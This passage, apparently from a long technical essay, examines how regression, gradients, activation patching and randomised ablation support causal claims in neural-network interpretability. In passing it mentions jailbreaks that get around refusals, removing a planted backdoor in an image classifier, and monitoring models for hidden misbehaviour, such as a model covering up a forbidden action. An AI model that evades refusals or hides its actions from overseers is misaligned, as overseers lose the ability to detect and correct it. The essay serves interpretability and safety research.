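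Inside a network, this reintroduces omitted-variable bias, just as dropping B from the toy regression returns the coefficient to 1.8. Joshi and colleagues describe an equivalent problem for refusal, where an activation may predict refusal only because earlier layers encode some other concept that affects both.

Even a complete SAE dictionary only approximates the activation x, leaving a reconstruction error, r. The later layers take x as input, so r is a cause of the output, but a regression on the feature strengths alone omits it. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured r in several public SAEs on small language models and found that it held between 6% and 22% of the variance in the activations. The bias from omitting r could still be large, because it also depends on how strongly the later layers respond to r. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024),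 in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used a linear function of the original activation to predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. This makes r likely to be correlated with the features, though the paper did not measure the bias that such a correlation would cause in a regression.

Adding every coordinate of r to the regression makes the full-layer argument valid again, since the features and r together determine x. But the features and r are all functions of x, so once a researcher fixes r and the other features, the remaining feature has little or no room to vary. With SAE features, as with raw activations, the researcher must therefore choose between omitting a cause and losing the variation needed to estimate an effect.

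### A straight line through a curved function

Even if a researcher records the full layer and the activations vary enough, a linear regression does not recover f, because f is nonlinear. Y is an exact function of h, so any gap between Y and the best linear fit in the population violates the zero conditional mean assumption. In a sample with fewer prompts than regressors, least squares can fit Y exactly, so the gap may not appear.

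The coefficient is again a weighted average of slopes. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) gives a version for a single regressor, in which the slope between two prompts whose feature strengths differ by ten units gets a hundred times the weight of the slope between two prompts one unit apart. The coefficient can therefore be far from the effect of a small change. Kunievsky points out that the line can fit the function's level well and still summarize local changes poorly.

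When the output depends nonlinearly on one activation, a linear regression can also assign a nonzero coefficient to another activation that the later layers don't use. Suppose that B is symmetric around zero and that the later layers compute Y = B². In the same layer, A equals B² + u, where u is independent of B and has a quarter of the variance of B². Regressing Y on A and B gives coefficients of 0.8 for A and 0 for B, although Y depends only on B. This happens even though the researcher has recorded every cause and A varies at every value of B, because B² is uncorrelated with B but strongly correlated with A.

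A more flexible regression could solve this by allowing B to have a nonlinear effect. *Semiparametrically efficient estimation of the average linear regression function* (2018) analyses another approach, which estimates a separate slope at each setting of the controls and averages these slopes over the population. In this example, this approach would correctly give A an average slope of zero. But it requires the feature to vary at every setting of the controls, which may not happen in a real layer.

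### Controlling for a later layer

The back-door criterion also excludes controls that the feature affects. An activation in a later layer is often a mediator, which carries part of the feature's effect to the output. Suppose B and D vary independently in one layer, the next layer computes C = 1.5·B + D, and the output is Y = C + 0.5·B. Raising B by one unit raises Y by 2. A regression on B and D gives B a coefficient of 2, but a regression on B and C gives it a coefficient of 0.5.

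The smaller number is the correct value of a different quantity, the controlled direct effect, which is the effect of changing B while holding C fixed. Zhao and Hastie show how much the two quantities can differ in the Boston data. House prices rise with distance from the city's employment centres, perhaps because areas near the centre have more crime. But when they held the other attributes fixed in a predictive model, prices fell with distance, with most of the drop very close to the city.

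*An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) warns that controlling for a later-layer feature can also create a spurious relationship. Suppose that D also affects the output without going through C, so that Y = C + 0.5·B + 3·D, and that the researcher has not recorded D. Regressing Y on B alone still gives the correct total effect of 2. Adding C changes the coefficient on B to −4, which is neither the total effect nor the direct effect of 0.5. Among prompts with the same C, those with a higher B must have a lower D, and the regression attributes the effect of the lower D to B.

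A regression on every activation in every layer is less useful than a regression on one layer. The output is an exact function of the final layer alone, so once the regression includes that layer, earlier features have no separate effect left to estimate.

The reconstruction error r of an SAE at a later layer is also a mediator. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, Li switched off single SAE features at layer 3 and examined layer 4, where the SAE keeps only the 16 strongest of 32,768 features. The set of 16 changed in 84% of cases. Li then wrote predicted feature strengths into layer 4 while holding r at its old value, and measured how well this reproduced the change in the model's preference for the correct verb form. When the predictions tracked which features entered and left the set, the average error in the estimated change was 0.285, worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change.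 When the model runs normally, r also changes, which cancels much of the jump caused by features entering and leaving. The test covered only one task and one pair of layers, but it shows that holding r fixed at a later layer can substantially alter the estimated effect.

### The gradient is available without a regression

A researcher who can record activations can usually also compute the network's gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each activation when the rest of the layer stays fixed. One backward pass computes it for every activation. In the toy network, the gradient is 0 for A and 2 for B on every prompt, even when v is zero and a regression cannot separate the two. The gradient is computed from f rather than from how activations vary together across prompts, so neither confounding nor collinearity affects it. For an SAE feature, the researcher takes the gradient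 along the feature's decoder direction, which holds r and the other features' strengths fixed.

At best, regression estimates an average of these gradients. If a layer's activations are jointly normal and none is an exact linear combination of the others, the population coefficients equal the average gradient. Regression is still useful when the gradient is unavailable, for example when the outcome is a human judgement of whether a long, randomly sampled reply counts as a refusal.

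The gradient describes only the effect of small changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of an output that rises steeply with a feature x and then levels off, 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034, so multiplying the gradient by the change in x would suggest that the feature hardly matters. If x were spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no confounding, a regression would give a slope of 0.73, which is a much better estimate of the effect of removing the feature.

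Language models contain many such functions. For example, attention weights level off when a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, and *AtP* (2024) shows that gradients can then miss components that matter. Attribution patching, the usual gradient shortcut, estimates the effect of replacing an activation by multiplying the gradient by the change in that activation. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that these estimates were weakly related to measured effects, with an R² of 0.27. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error to the function's curvature at the starting point and corrects for it with one more derivative calculation.

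In Li's results, the gradient was much less accurate for a large change than for a small one. When Li reduced a layer-3 feature by a tenth, the median error in the gradient's prediction for the layer-4 features was 1.7% of the true change. When Li removed the feature entirely, the error was 74%. A corrected method that recomputed which features were in the top 16 reduced the error to 12%, but it took 10.3 milliseconds for 48 interventions on a graphics processor. Rerunning the layer for each intervention gave the exact answer and took 2.93 milliseconds in total.

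## What does activation patching add, and what must it assume?

Activation patching reruns a network with one activation changed, which gives the exact effect of that change, whatever its size. It needs no regression or gradient, only a copy of the network that lets a researcher overwrite an activation partway through a run.

### The procedure

A patching experiment starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and "In France, people commonly speak". The clean prompt produces the behaviour under study, here the answer "Turkish", and the corrupted prompt does not. The two should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. The researcher then

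1. runs the clean prompt and saves its activations;
2. runs the corrupted prompt and records the output;
3. runs the corrupted prompt again, overwrites one chosen activation with its saved clean value, and lets the network compute everything after it as usual;
4. compares the output of the patched run with the other two.

The comparison needs a single number, for instance the logit of "Turkish" minus the logit of "French". Asiaee rescales it as

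recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the patch recovers 6/8, or 75%, of the clean behaviour. Asiaee also limits the score to between 0 and 1, which makes its average easier to bound statistically but loses some information. A patch that made the model favour "French" even more strongly would score 0, the same as a patch with no effect.

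The chosen activation may be a whole layer, the output of one attention head, a single neuron or a direction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats many of these variants as replacements of a subspace of the activations. In each case the later layers respond to the replacement, so patching measures a total effect. In the earlier example with mediator C, a patch that raises B by one unit gives the total effect of 2, and holding C at its old value during the patched run gives the direct effect of 0.5.

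In the toy network, where Y = 0·A + 2·B, a clean prompt with A = 1 and B = 1.2 gives an output of 2.4, and a corrupted prompt with A = 0 and B = 0.2 gives 0.4. Copying the clean value of A into the corrupted run leaves the output at 0.4, a recovery of 0. Copying B instead raises the output to 2.4, a recovery of 1. The regression coefficient of 1.8 on A suggested a large effect, but one patched run shows that A has no effect on the output for this prompt.

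### Holland's problem and the second run

Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same unit, which Holland (1986) called the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. For example, a child who spends fourth grade on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend it on the standard one.

Holland contrasts the child with a light switch. Someone who flicks the switch and sees the light come on will feel that they have observed both outcomes. But if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening, the experiment would show little about the switch's effect. Holland names two assumptions that would justify treating the two observations as both outcomes. Temporal stability means that the outcome without the treatment doesn't depend on when the trial happens. Causal transience means that an earlier trial doesn't affect a later one. For most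 subjects of research, scientists can make these assumptions plausible but can't prove them.

Both assumptions hold for a network with fixed weights, because the forward pass is deterministic and leaves the weights unchanged. In an example from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), a small network with true-or-false inputs outputs −1.2, meaning false. Setting one hidden unit to 1.34 instead of −0.34 changes the output on the same input to 0.48, meaning true.

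The two runs still happen at different times, so patching relies on the same kind of assumption that a laboratory scientist uses to address Holland's problem. But here the researcher can check the assumption by inspecting the code and running the same prompt twice to see whether the outputs match. They may not match if the model samples its reply at random, but the researcher can then compare logits or fix the random seed. Causal transience can fail if someone tests a patch and then continues the same conversation, because the altered reply becomes part of the next prompt.

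Patching gives the effect on each prompt separately, so a researcher can see directly how the effect varies between prompts. A randomised trial yields only one outcome per unit, so it can estimate only an average effect over many units. If a drug helps half the patients and harms the other half equally, that average is zero.

### What becomes of the usual assumptions

Patching an activation satisfies the assumption of **unconfounded assignment** for that activation, because the researcher sets its value instead of the prompt. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how an intervention removes every arrow into the altered variable in a causal diagram. This breaks the path A ← prompt → B → Y that produced the misleading 1.8.

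However, patching protects against confounding only when the researcher attributes the effect to the activation as a whole, rather than to one feature it encodes. The activations at "Turkey" and "France" may differ in what they encode about language, continent and currency, and a patch copies all of those differences at once. If the researcher attributes the result to language alone, the differences in continent and currency are confounders.

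**No interference** requires that one unit's outcome not depend on another unit's treatment. Vaccine trials can violate this, because vaccinating one person may protect their neighbours. The assumption normally holds when each unit is a separate forward pass, because the passes share only the fixed weights. It fails if the researcher counts the token positions of one prompt as separate units, because attention can carry an edit at one position to later positions.

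**Consistency** holds by construction if the treatment is an exact activation. Overwriting an activation with the value it already has should leave the output unchanged, which makes a useful test of the patching code. Consistency can fail when the researcher's description of the treatment fits more than one edit. Suppose someone defines a feature of the toy network as the sum A + B and asks what happens when it rises by 1. Adding 1 to A doesn't change the output, adding 1 to B raises the output by 2, and adding 0.5 to each raises it by 1. All of these edits give the feature the same value, so there is no single Y(d) until the researcher specifies the edit.

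The choice of corrupted prompt matters for a similar reason. Holland stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, such as a drug compared with a placebo. In patching, the corrupted prompt provides the comparison. If B were 1.2 on both prompts, patching it would change nothing, even though the output depends only on B. Likewise, an attention head that handles the grammar of "people commonly speak" could be essential to the answer and show no effect, because the Turkish and French prompts share their grammar.

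**Positivity.** Patching can create combinations of values that never occur in ordinary runs, so it can separate A from B in the toy network even when v is zero, where regression could not. Suppose a clean prompt has A = 1 and B = 0.9, and a corrupted prompt has both at zero. Copying A from the clean run into the corrupted run gives an output of 0, while copying B gives 1.8, so the output depends on B and not on A. However, no prompt would produce A = 1 with B = 0, and a real network's response to such a state may not reflect how it behaves on ordinary prompts.

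### From a changed output to a mechanism

Suppose a researcher reports that replacing one activation with a specific value, on a specific prompt, changed the logit difference from −4 to 2. This claim assumes only that the code overwrote the intended numbers and that the network gives the same output when rerun. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says patching allows "definitive causal claims", which is fair for a claim this narrow.

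Researchers usually want to conclude more, for example that an attention head is the mechanism by which the model recalls languages. That conclusion covers prompts they have not tried, so they have to estimate the average recovery over a population of prompts from a sample, even though each run is exact. Asiaee uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, to show that 738 prompt pairs are enough to estimate this average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The pairs must be drawn independently from the population that the claim is about. The researcher must also fix the number of pairs in advance, because checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good invalidates the interval.

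Calling a component "the mechanism" also suggests that the behaviour depends on it alone. Suppose the output is the larger of two activations, B and C, and that both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Copying the clean B into the corrupted run fully restores the output. Copying the corrupted B into the clean run changes nothing, because C is still 1. B is therefore sufficient for the output but not necessary. A researcher who only removed components one at a time would find no effect for B or C. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this failure overdetermination.

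That paper also warns against inferring a causal chain from separately tested links. Suppose switching on a component P raises M from 1 to 2, and the output is on whenever M is above zero. P affects M, and setting M to zero would turn the output off, but P has no effect on the output. To show that P affects the output, a researcher has to patch P and measure the output. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) points out that even then, the measured effect includes an interaction with the state of other components.

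*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends checking several results together. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should hold on examples left out of the analysis. It also recommends patching unrelated states as a control. Together, these tests provide much better evidence than a single patch, though backup components could make a real mechanism fail the ablation test.

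### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's causal ladder to describe how far a claim goes beyond its evidence. The ladder separates associational, interventional and counterfactual questions, and evidence for a weaker kind of claim does not by itself establish a stronger one. They illustrate it with refusal:

- An associational question asks whether a layer's activations predict refusal. If they do, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer need not compute it.
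- An interventional question asks whether replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses. If so, the edit affects refusal under the tested conditions. That doesn't make the layer *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may not carry over to new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.
- A counterfactual question concerns one particular run. Given a prompt on which a jailbreak worked, it asks what change to the activations would have made the model refuse.

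Joshi and colleagues classify patching as interventional rather than counterfactual evidence. Their example is a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The counterfactual question is what the model would have output if layer 5 had held its activation from "The Colosseum is in". In Pearl's account, answering such a question takes three steps. The researcher infers the background factors behind what actually happened (abduction), makes the change (action), and works out the result with those factors held fixed (prediction). Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs the action but lacks the structural model needed for the other two steps.

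This is too strict for claims about exact activations. In Asiaee's formal description of a network, the input is the only background factor. The researcher already has the input, so there is nothing to infer, and the network's own code is the structural model. Rerunning the Eiffel Tower prompt with the Colosseum activation therefore gives the counterfactual output for that prompt. If the model samples its replies, the random seed is another background factor, which the researcher can also record. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning in transformers, but the two do coincide when the prompt is recorded, the seed is fixed and the edit is exact.

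Their argument is much stronger for claims about concepts, such as the claim that the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. The network's code does not specify which activations would have been different in that case. The researcher needs a further model of how the concept of harm relates to the activations, and a successful patch doesn't supply one.

This distinction affects how to read their survey of interpretability papers. Of the 99 claims whose wording could be read as stronger than the evidence, 76 were one level too strong and 23 were two levels too strong. The one-level gaps typically came from using phrases like "the circuit" to describe interventions such as patching. Language models did both the initial and repeat coding, with moderate agreement on the strength of the claims (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the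 level expected by chance). The count also treats all mechanistic language as counterfactual, so it mixes claims that a rerun could settle with claims about concepts that a rerun could not settle.

### Which assumptions do papers state?

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that papers should list the assumptions a causal conclusion requires in addition to the measured effect. Their examples cover four families of methods.

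| Method | Result that papers usually report | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in an output score | The chosen components cover every causal route; the patch does not activate routes that are normally idle; the score captures the behaviour of interest |
| SAE features | Change in behaviour under steering | The dictionary matches the model's own features; its entries do not split into simpler ones; each stands for one concept; no relevant feature is missing |
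| Causal abstraction, which matches a network to a simpler causal model | How well the two agree | The match survives interventions; the search has found a real match and not an artefact |
| Probing followed by ablation | Change in behaviour after removal | The concept is concentrated in the part removed; the removal is complete; the change reflects that concept |

Some of these assumptions are known to fail. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues, who trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one. An SAE's features therefore depend partly on the size the researcher chose, which makes it harder to treat them as the model's own units.

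The assumptions in the patching row are necessary when a researcher calls the chosen components the circuit for a task, or says that they explain the model's ordinary behaviour. A researcher who reports only what a patch did to the output does not have to assume that the components cover every route, or that the patch left idle routes inactive. Even if the patch activated an idle route, the measured change would still be the patch's effect.

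Lin and Liu write that "Validation is not identification." By validation they mean evidence such as a patching effect or a good match between a circuit and the full model. Identification requires reasons why that evidence singles out the proposed mechanism. They call it "validation metric substitution" when a paper reports the evidence as causal support without separately stating the assumptions.

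They looked for this in ten deliberately chosen papers, all assessed by a single coder. None had a section dedicated to identification assumptions. Six discussed assumptions in part, and four stated none. Five made the substitution fully, three made it partly, and the two that avoided it were mainly critiques of existing methods. The coder searched the main text, so the result describes what those ten papers contain, but it cannot show how common the pattern is.

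Their larger audit covered 30 papers with two coders, and again neither recorded a dedicated section. Lin and Liu counted 19 papers making the substitution when they settled disagreements in the papers' favour, and 26 when they settled them against the papers. The stricter count included all six SAE papers but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that earlier work on the failures of patching has made researchers in that area more careful.

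The larger audit is much weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. They could not tell from an abstract whether the main text had a section on assumptions, so a count of zero out of 30 was close to guaranteed. A paper could also report a patching score in its abstract, explain its assumptions in the methods section, and still count as making the substitution.

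The coders also disagreed about how far each paper disclosed its assumptions. They agreed on 57% of papers, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.26 out of a possible 1. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear or that abstracts contain too little to judge. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the coders read only abstracts and that the count of substitutions is uncertain, yet they still treat the zero as a robust finding. Supporting that claim would require an audit of the full texts.

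### The disclosure proposal

The case for disclosure doesn't depend on those counts. Lin and Liu borrow the practice from econometrics, where authors are expected to state the assumptions behind a causal estimate. Under their proposal, a paper would

1. state in the abstract whether its claim is causal or associational;
2. name the strategy that identifies any causal claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each;
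4. give a test for each core assumption, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a finding that would count against it;
5. discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were wrong.

Lin and Liu apply their proposal to a well-known study by Wang and colleagues (2023) of how the language model GPT-2 Small identifies which of two named people is receiving something. The proposal would have required Wang and colleagues to state that their circuit contained every route for the task, that patching did not activate parallel routes, and that the difference between the two names' logits captured the behaviour. Lin and Liu also say that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the problem of parallel routes. That is unfair, because Wang and colleagues reported backup heads that take over when the main ones are switched off, and Joshi and colleagues cite the study as evidence that other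 pathways can do the same job. The example shows that a search for dedicated sections can miss an assumption that researchers investigated thoroughly but did not put under a separate heading.

### Is it enough that an edit works?

Many researchers would answer that interpretability is engineering and should be judged by its uses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and now tries to solve AI safety problems directly, measuring progress by empirical feedback. Someone who wants to stop a model from giving dangerous instructions may not care whether an edit acts on *the* refusal mechanism, as long as the model refuses dangerous requests and still handles ordinary ones.

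Lin and Liu reply that their proposal covers only papers that make causal claims. An engineering paper can describe a system and how well it worked without making claims about the mechanism. This division is reasonable, but engineering papers often include the claim that an edit changed the model's behaviour, which is itself causal. For that narrow claim, readers mostly need a description of the edit, the prompts and the metric.

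Others object that formal rules are premature, or that authors would fill the new sections with boilerplate. Lin and Liu answer that they are not imposing any particular causal framework, and that reviewers should look for substantive assumptions and possible falsifiers. Boilerplate is still a serious worry, because a list of standard assumptions copied from a template would satisfy much of the proposal while telling readers little about the experiment.

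Joshi and colleagues give a different reply to the pragmatic view, arguing that success on a test task is useful only if it predicts success on the real one. They cite several interpretability methods that failed when conditions changed, including edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and probes that became unreliable on a new distribution of inputs. If two explanations fit the test equally well but predict different behavior in deployment, an engineer cannot tell from the test score which to trust.

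An engineer can partly answer this objection by testing on more varied prompts, without identifying a mechanism. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing helps, and say that checking whether their framework predicts failures in advance is future work. The engineering view is most convincing where the tests resemble the conditions of use. It is weaker for new jailbreaks, because a test set can't include attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

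Some uses of interpretability also require causal claims. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks fully towards work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. That work includes monitoring models for misbehaviour that they do not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Prediction may be enough for monitoring. But to explain why a model tried to cover up a forbidden action, researchers must establish which factors caused the decision, and a feature that was active at the time may not have been one of them.

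## Can randomised interventions make regression coefficients causal?

A patching experiment usually changes one component at a time, and a large network has tens of thousands of components. Regression can estimate many effects from one dataset, but its coefficients are causal only if the regressors varied for a suitable reason. A researcher can meet this condition by randomly choosing which components to switch off, then regressing the output on those choices.

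In the toy network, Y = 0·A + 2·B. On each run of a prompt where A = 1 and B = 1, the researcher tosses a separate coin for each activation and sets that activation to zero if its coin lands tails. The output is 2 when B stays on and 0 when B is off, regardless of A. Regressing Y on indicators for whether A and B stayed on therefore gives coefficients of 0 for A and 2 for B, whereas the regression on recorded activations gave A a coefficient of 1.8.

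Randomisation works because the coins are independent of the prompt and of each other. If the researcher left B's indicator out of the regression, B would still be an omitted cause with an effect of 2, but its average would no longer change with A's indicator. The δ in the formula for omitted-variable bias, βδ, would be zero, so the coefficient on A would still centre on 0. The coins also produce all four on-off combinations of A and B, so the regression has the positivity that recorded activations often lack.

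### Regression on tens of thousands of components

Shah and colleagues' regression on switched-off filters is an example of this method, which they call COAR (component attribution via regression). They tested each example's coefficients by switching off new random sets of components and predicting the output as a constant plus the sum of the coefficients of the components left on. The last column below gives the average correlation between predicted and actual outputs for new sets of the same size as those used in fitting.

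| Network and task | Components | Share off per run | Runs per example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small photographs | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

A correlation of 0.65 means the predictions account for about 42% of the variance in the outputs. Some of the rest comes from interactions, which a sum of separate effects can't express, and some from sampling error. With a fifth as many runs, the correlation for ResNet-18 fell from about 0.7 to 0.65.

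On ResNet-50, Shah and colleagues also switched off each filter by itself and added up the effects. Each effect is exact, but the sums had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual outputs. Switching off one filter measures its effect when every other filter is on, whereas the test switched off more than 1,100 filters at once.

The coefficients were also useful for choosing edits. One image classifier had a planted backdoor that made it label images with a small blue square as "airplane". Switching off 25 filters chosen by their coefficients raised accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%, and changed accuracy on other images by no more than 1%.

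The data determine the differences between these coefficients, and so their ranking, but not their overall level, because every run switches off the same number of components. The on-off indicators therefore always add up to the same total, so adding a constant to every coefficient and adjusting the intercept leaves all the predictions unchanged. In the toy network, switching off exactly one activation per run gives an output of 0 when only A is on and 2 when only B is on. Coefficients of 0 and 2 with an intercept of 0 fit these results, but so do −1 and 1 with an intercept of 1. Using a separate coin flip to decide whether each component is switched off would also determine the overall level.

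### What does each coefficient average over?

If each component of a network is left on independently with a given probability, its regression coefficient is the average difference it makes to the output, taken over random sets of the other components left on. When components interact, this is not generally the effect of switching off one component in an otherwise intact network. Marichal and Mathonet (2010) derive the result in game theory, in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*. They find the best linear approximation to the worth of a coalition that players join independently, each with a given probability. The players correspond to components, and the coalition to the set left on.

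The ablation rate is therefore part of the estimand. Suppose B and C are both 1 on some prompt. In one network the output is the larger of the two, as in the earlier example of overdetermination. In another it is their product, so the output needs both. The coefficient on B depends on how often C is off:

| How often C is off | Output is the larger of B and C | Output is B × C |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1 |
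| 10% of runs | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 50% of runs | 0.5 | 0.5 |

B's coefficient is the same in both networks when the interventions are decided by coin flips, but at a rate of 10%, B looks nearly useless in the first network and nearly essential in the second.

Statisticians met the same issue in factorial experiments, which test several treatments at once. According to *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), Frank Yates defined the "main effect" of a treatment as the average of its effects with the other treatment absent and present. This average is the coin-flip coefficient. Yates advised that researchers will usually want the two effects separately if the treatments interact. The same experiment can be used to estimate each one, with a standard error √2 times that of the main effect.

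The product example also shows that a coefficient can be causal even when the zero conditional mean assumption fails. When coin flips set both components, the best linear fit predicts 0.75 with both on, but the output is 1. The error at that setting therefore averages 0.25 instead of zero, which violates the assumption. B's coefficient of 0.5 is still causal because it is the average of B's true effects, which are 1 when C is on and 0 when C is off.

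Results from COAR fit this account. Shah and colleagues fitted one set of coefficients with 5% of ResNet-50's filters turned off and another with 10% turned off. The 5% set better predicted the effects of small ablations, while the 10% set did better on large ones. A lower ablation rate keeps the network closer to its normal state but leaves fewer runs in which any given component is off.

The coefficient also depends on what replaces the ablated activation. In the toy network, replacing B = 1 with zero lowers the output by 2, but replacing it with a dataset average of 0.9 lowers it by only 0.2. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-2 Small has to identify which of two people receives something. Replacing the outputs of five attention heads with their averages raised the correct name's lead over the other name by 0.14 logits, while replacing them with zeros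 raised it by 0.77.

### Finding a few heads with a hundred tests

COAR uses more runs than there are components. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) used far fewer runs by assuming that only a few attention heads matter for a task and that their effects roughly add up. They switched off random sets of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and measured accuracy on 100 maths problems each time. They then fitted a lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero.

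With 100 such tests, the method chose five heads whose removal lowered maths accuracy by 48 percentage points. Testing every head once and removing the five most important lowered it by about the same amount. Retesting the heads after each removal lowered it by 55 points but took 5,120 tests. Over three random seeds, the 100-test method lowered maths accuracy by an average of 41 points, while accuracy on general benchmarks fell by only 1 point.

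The method was much less reliable at ranking heads. On average, it found only half of the top two heads from the one-at-a-time search and a fifth of the top ten. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads account for most of the effect, so the order of the others is mostly noise. This explains the misses in the top ten better than those in the top two.

Randomisation makes the regressors causal here, but 100 measurements can't determine 1,024 coefficients without the sparsity assumption. Bair and colleagues also treat interactions between heads as noise. *ProxySPEX* (2025), which estimates interactions as well as separate effects, attributed a larger share of the response to interactions in the deeper layers of the same model.

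### Designing the measurements

Erramilli describes single patches, gradients and random ablations with one equation,

y = Ax + w.

Each row of A records which components an intervention changed and by how much. The vector y holds the measured responses, x holds the unknown effects, and w holds the errors of the linear prediction. These errors change with the intervention because the network is nonlinear and different edits evaluate it at different points. This makes them unlike the noise in a textbook measurement problem, which is unrelated to the design.

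The size of the intervention, ε, shows why this matters. Erramilli divides each response by ε, so that large and small interventions are comparable, and proves a bound on the error of the form

|w| ≤ cε + τ/ε + ν.

The constant c depends on the network's curvature and on how far the edit moves the activations. The term τ comes from error in the raw response, and ν covers the remaining sampling error. Large edits increase the error from curvature, while very small ones magnify τ. If c, τ and ν don't change with ε, the bound is lowest at ε = √(τ/c).

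Erramilli recommends starting with the measurements that take the least compute and could still represent the effects, then predicting the results of interventions left out of the fit. If the errors stay large, the researcher adds interaction terms or changes the set of components. In a small transformer with 32 components, estimates from 12 combined interventions had a correlation of 0.989 with the effects of patching each component separately. This worked because four components accounted for 98% of the total squared effect.

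The need for interaction terms varied between models. On the GPT-2 Small task, separate effects explained 75% of the variance under new ablations, and adding one interaction between groups of heads raised this to 89%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, separate effects for eight steering directions explained 98% of the variance in a refusal score, and adding 28 pairwise terms gave no detectable improvement. The Qwen test used edits of size 0.75, between the sizes of 0.5 and 1.0 used for fitting, so it provides little evidence about stronger steering.

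Erramilli acknowledges that the measurements cannot determine which components or directions to treat as the units. For example, a small transformer was compiled from a known program to detect the letter A followed by B. With the program unchanged, separate effects predicted the detector perfectly when the chosen coordinates included the finished detector, but explained only about half its variance when the coordinates recorded just the previous and current letters.

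Successful control of the output cannot identify the internal mechanism either, because a direction can steer a model without representing the concept being studied. The estimates also depend on the prompts. If the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, the average effect may not describe any of them.

### How precise are the estimates?

Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the figure of 738 prompt pairs for patching, also applies to regression on random ablations. Marichal and Mathonet's formula expresses the coefficient on a component as the average of

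Y(Z − p) / (p(1 − p)),

where Z is 1 if the component is on and p is the probability of that. If Y lies between 0 and 1, estimating the coefficient to within 0.05 with 95% confidence requires about 11,800 runs at p = 0.5 and about 91,000 at p = 0.9. These are worst-case figures for one coefficient, and a regression that accounts for the other components can need far fewer runs. They do show why a low ablation rate is expensive.

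Asiaee uses confidence sequences to reduce the number of runs needed to estimate average scores. These are intervals that stay valid however often a researcher checks them and whenever the experiment stops. One version, based on a betting argument, narrows faster when the scores vary little. For a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 Small, this version needed 102 runs to establish an average recovery of at least 0.90, while a version based on Hoeffding's inequality needed 1,875.

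A researcher who notices failures may want to test more interventions like them, but a plain average would then reflect the researcher's choices more than the original population. Asiaee corrects for this by giving less weight to interventions the researcher oversamples. In one high-scoring case, this focused sampling took 131 runs, compared with 64 for ordinary random sampling, so it is more useful for finding failures than for confirming success.

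The population of interventions can matter more than the width of the interval. Asiaee compared a digit classifier with a pruned version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, swapping activations between images in both networks and checking whether their answers still matched. They matched 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee also warns that the method solves an estimation problem, not an identification problem. A narrow interval means the researcher has measured the chosen average precisely, even if the circuit is the wrong explanation.

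### Can a change to the prompt serve as an instrument?

All the methods above overwrite something inside the network. Editing the prompt avoids this and keeps every activation in a state that the network reaches by itself. Economists have a technique that seems to fit, the instrumental variable. An instrument is a variable that changes the regressor and so supplies variation free of confounding. *Kernel Instrumental Variable Regression* (2019) lists three conditions:

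- Relevance: the instrument changes the regressor.
- Unconfoundedness: the instrument is independent of the omitted causes.
- Exclusion: the instrument affects the outcome only through the regressor.

Two-stage least squares, the standard method, first predicts the regressor from the instrument and then regresses the outcome on that prediction. With one instrument, the estimate is the instrument's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the regressor.

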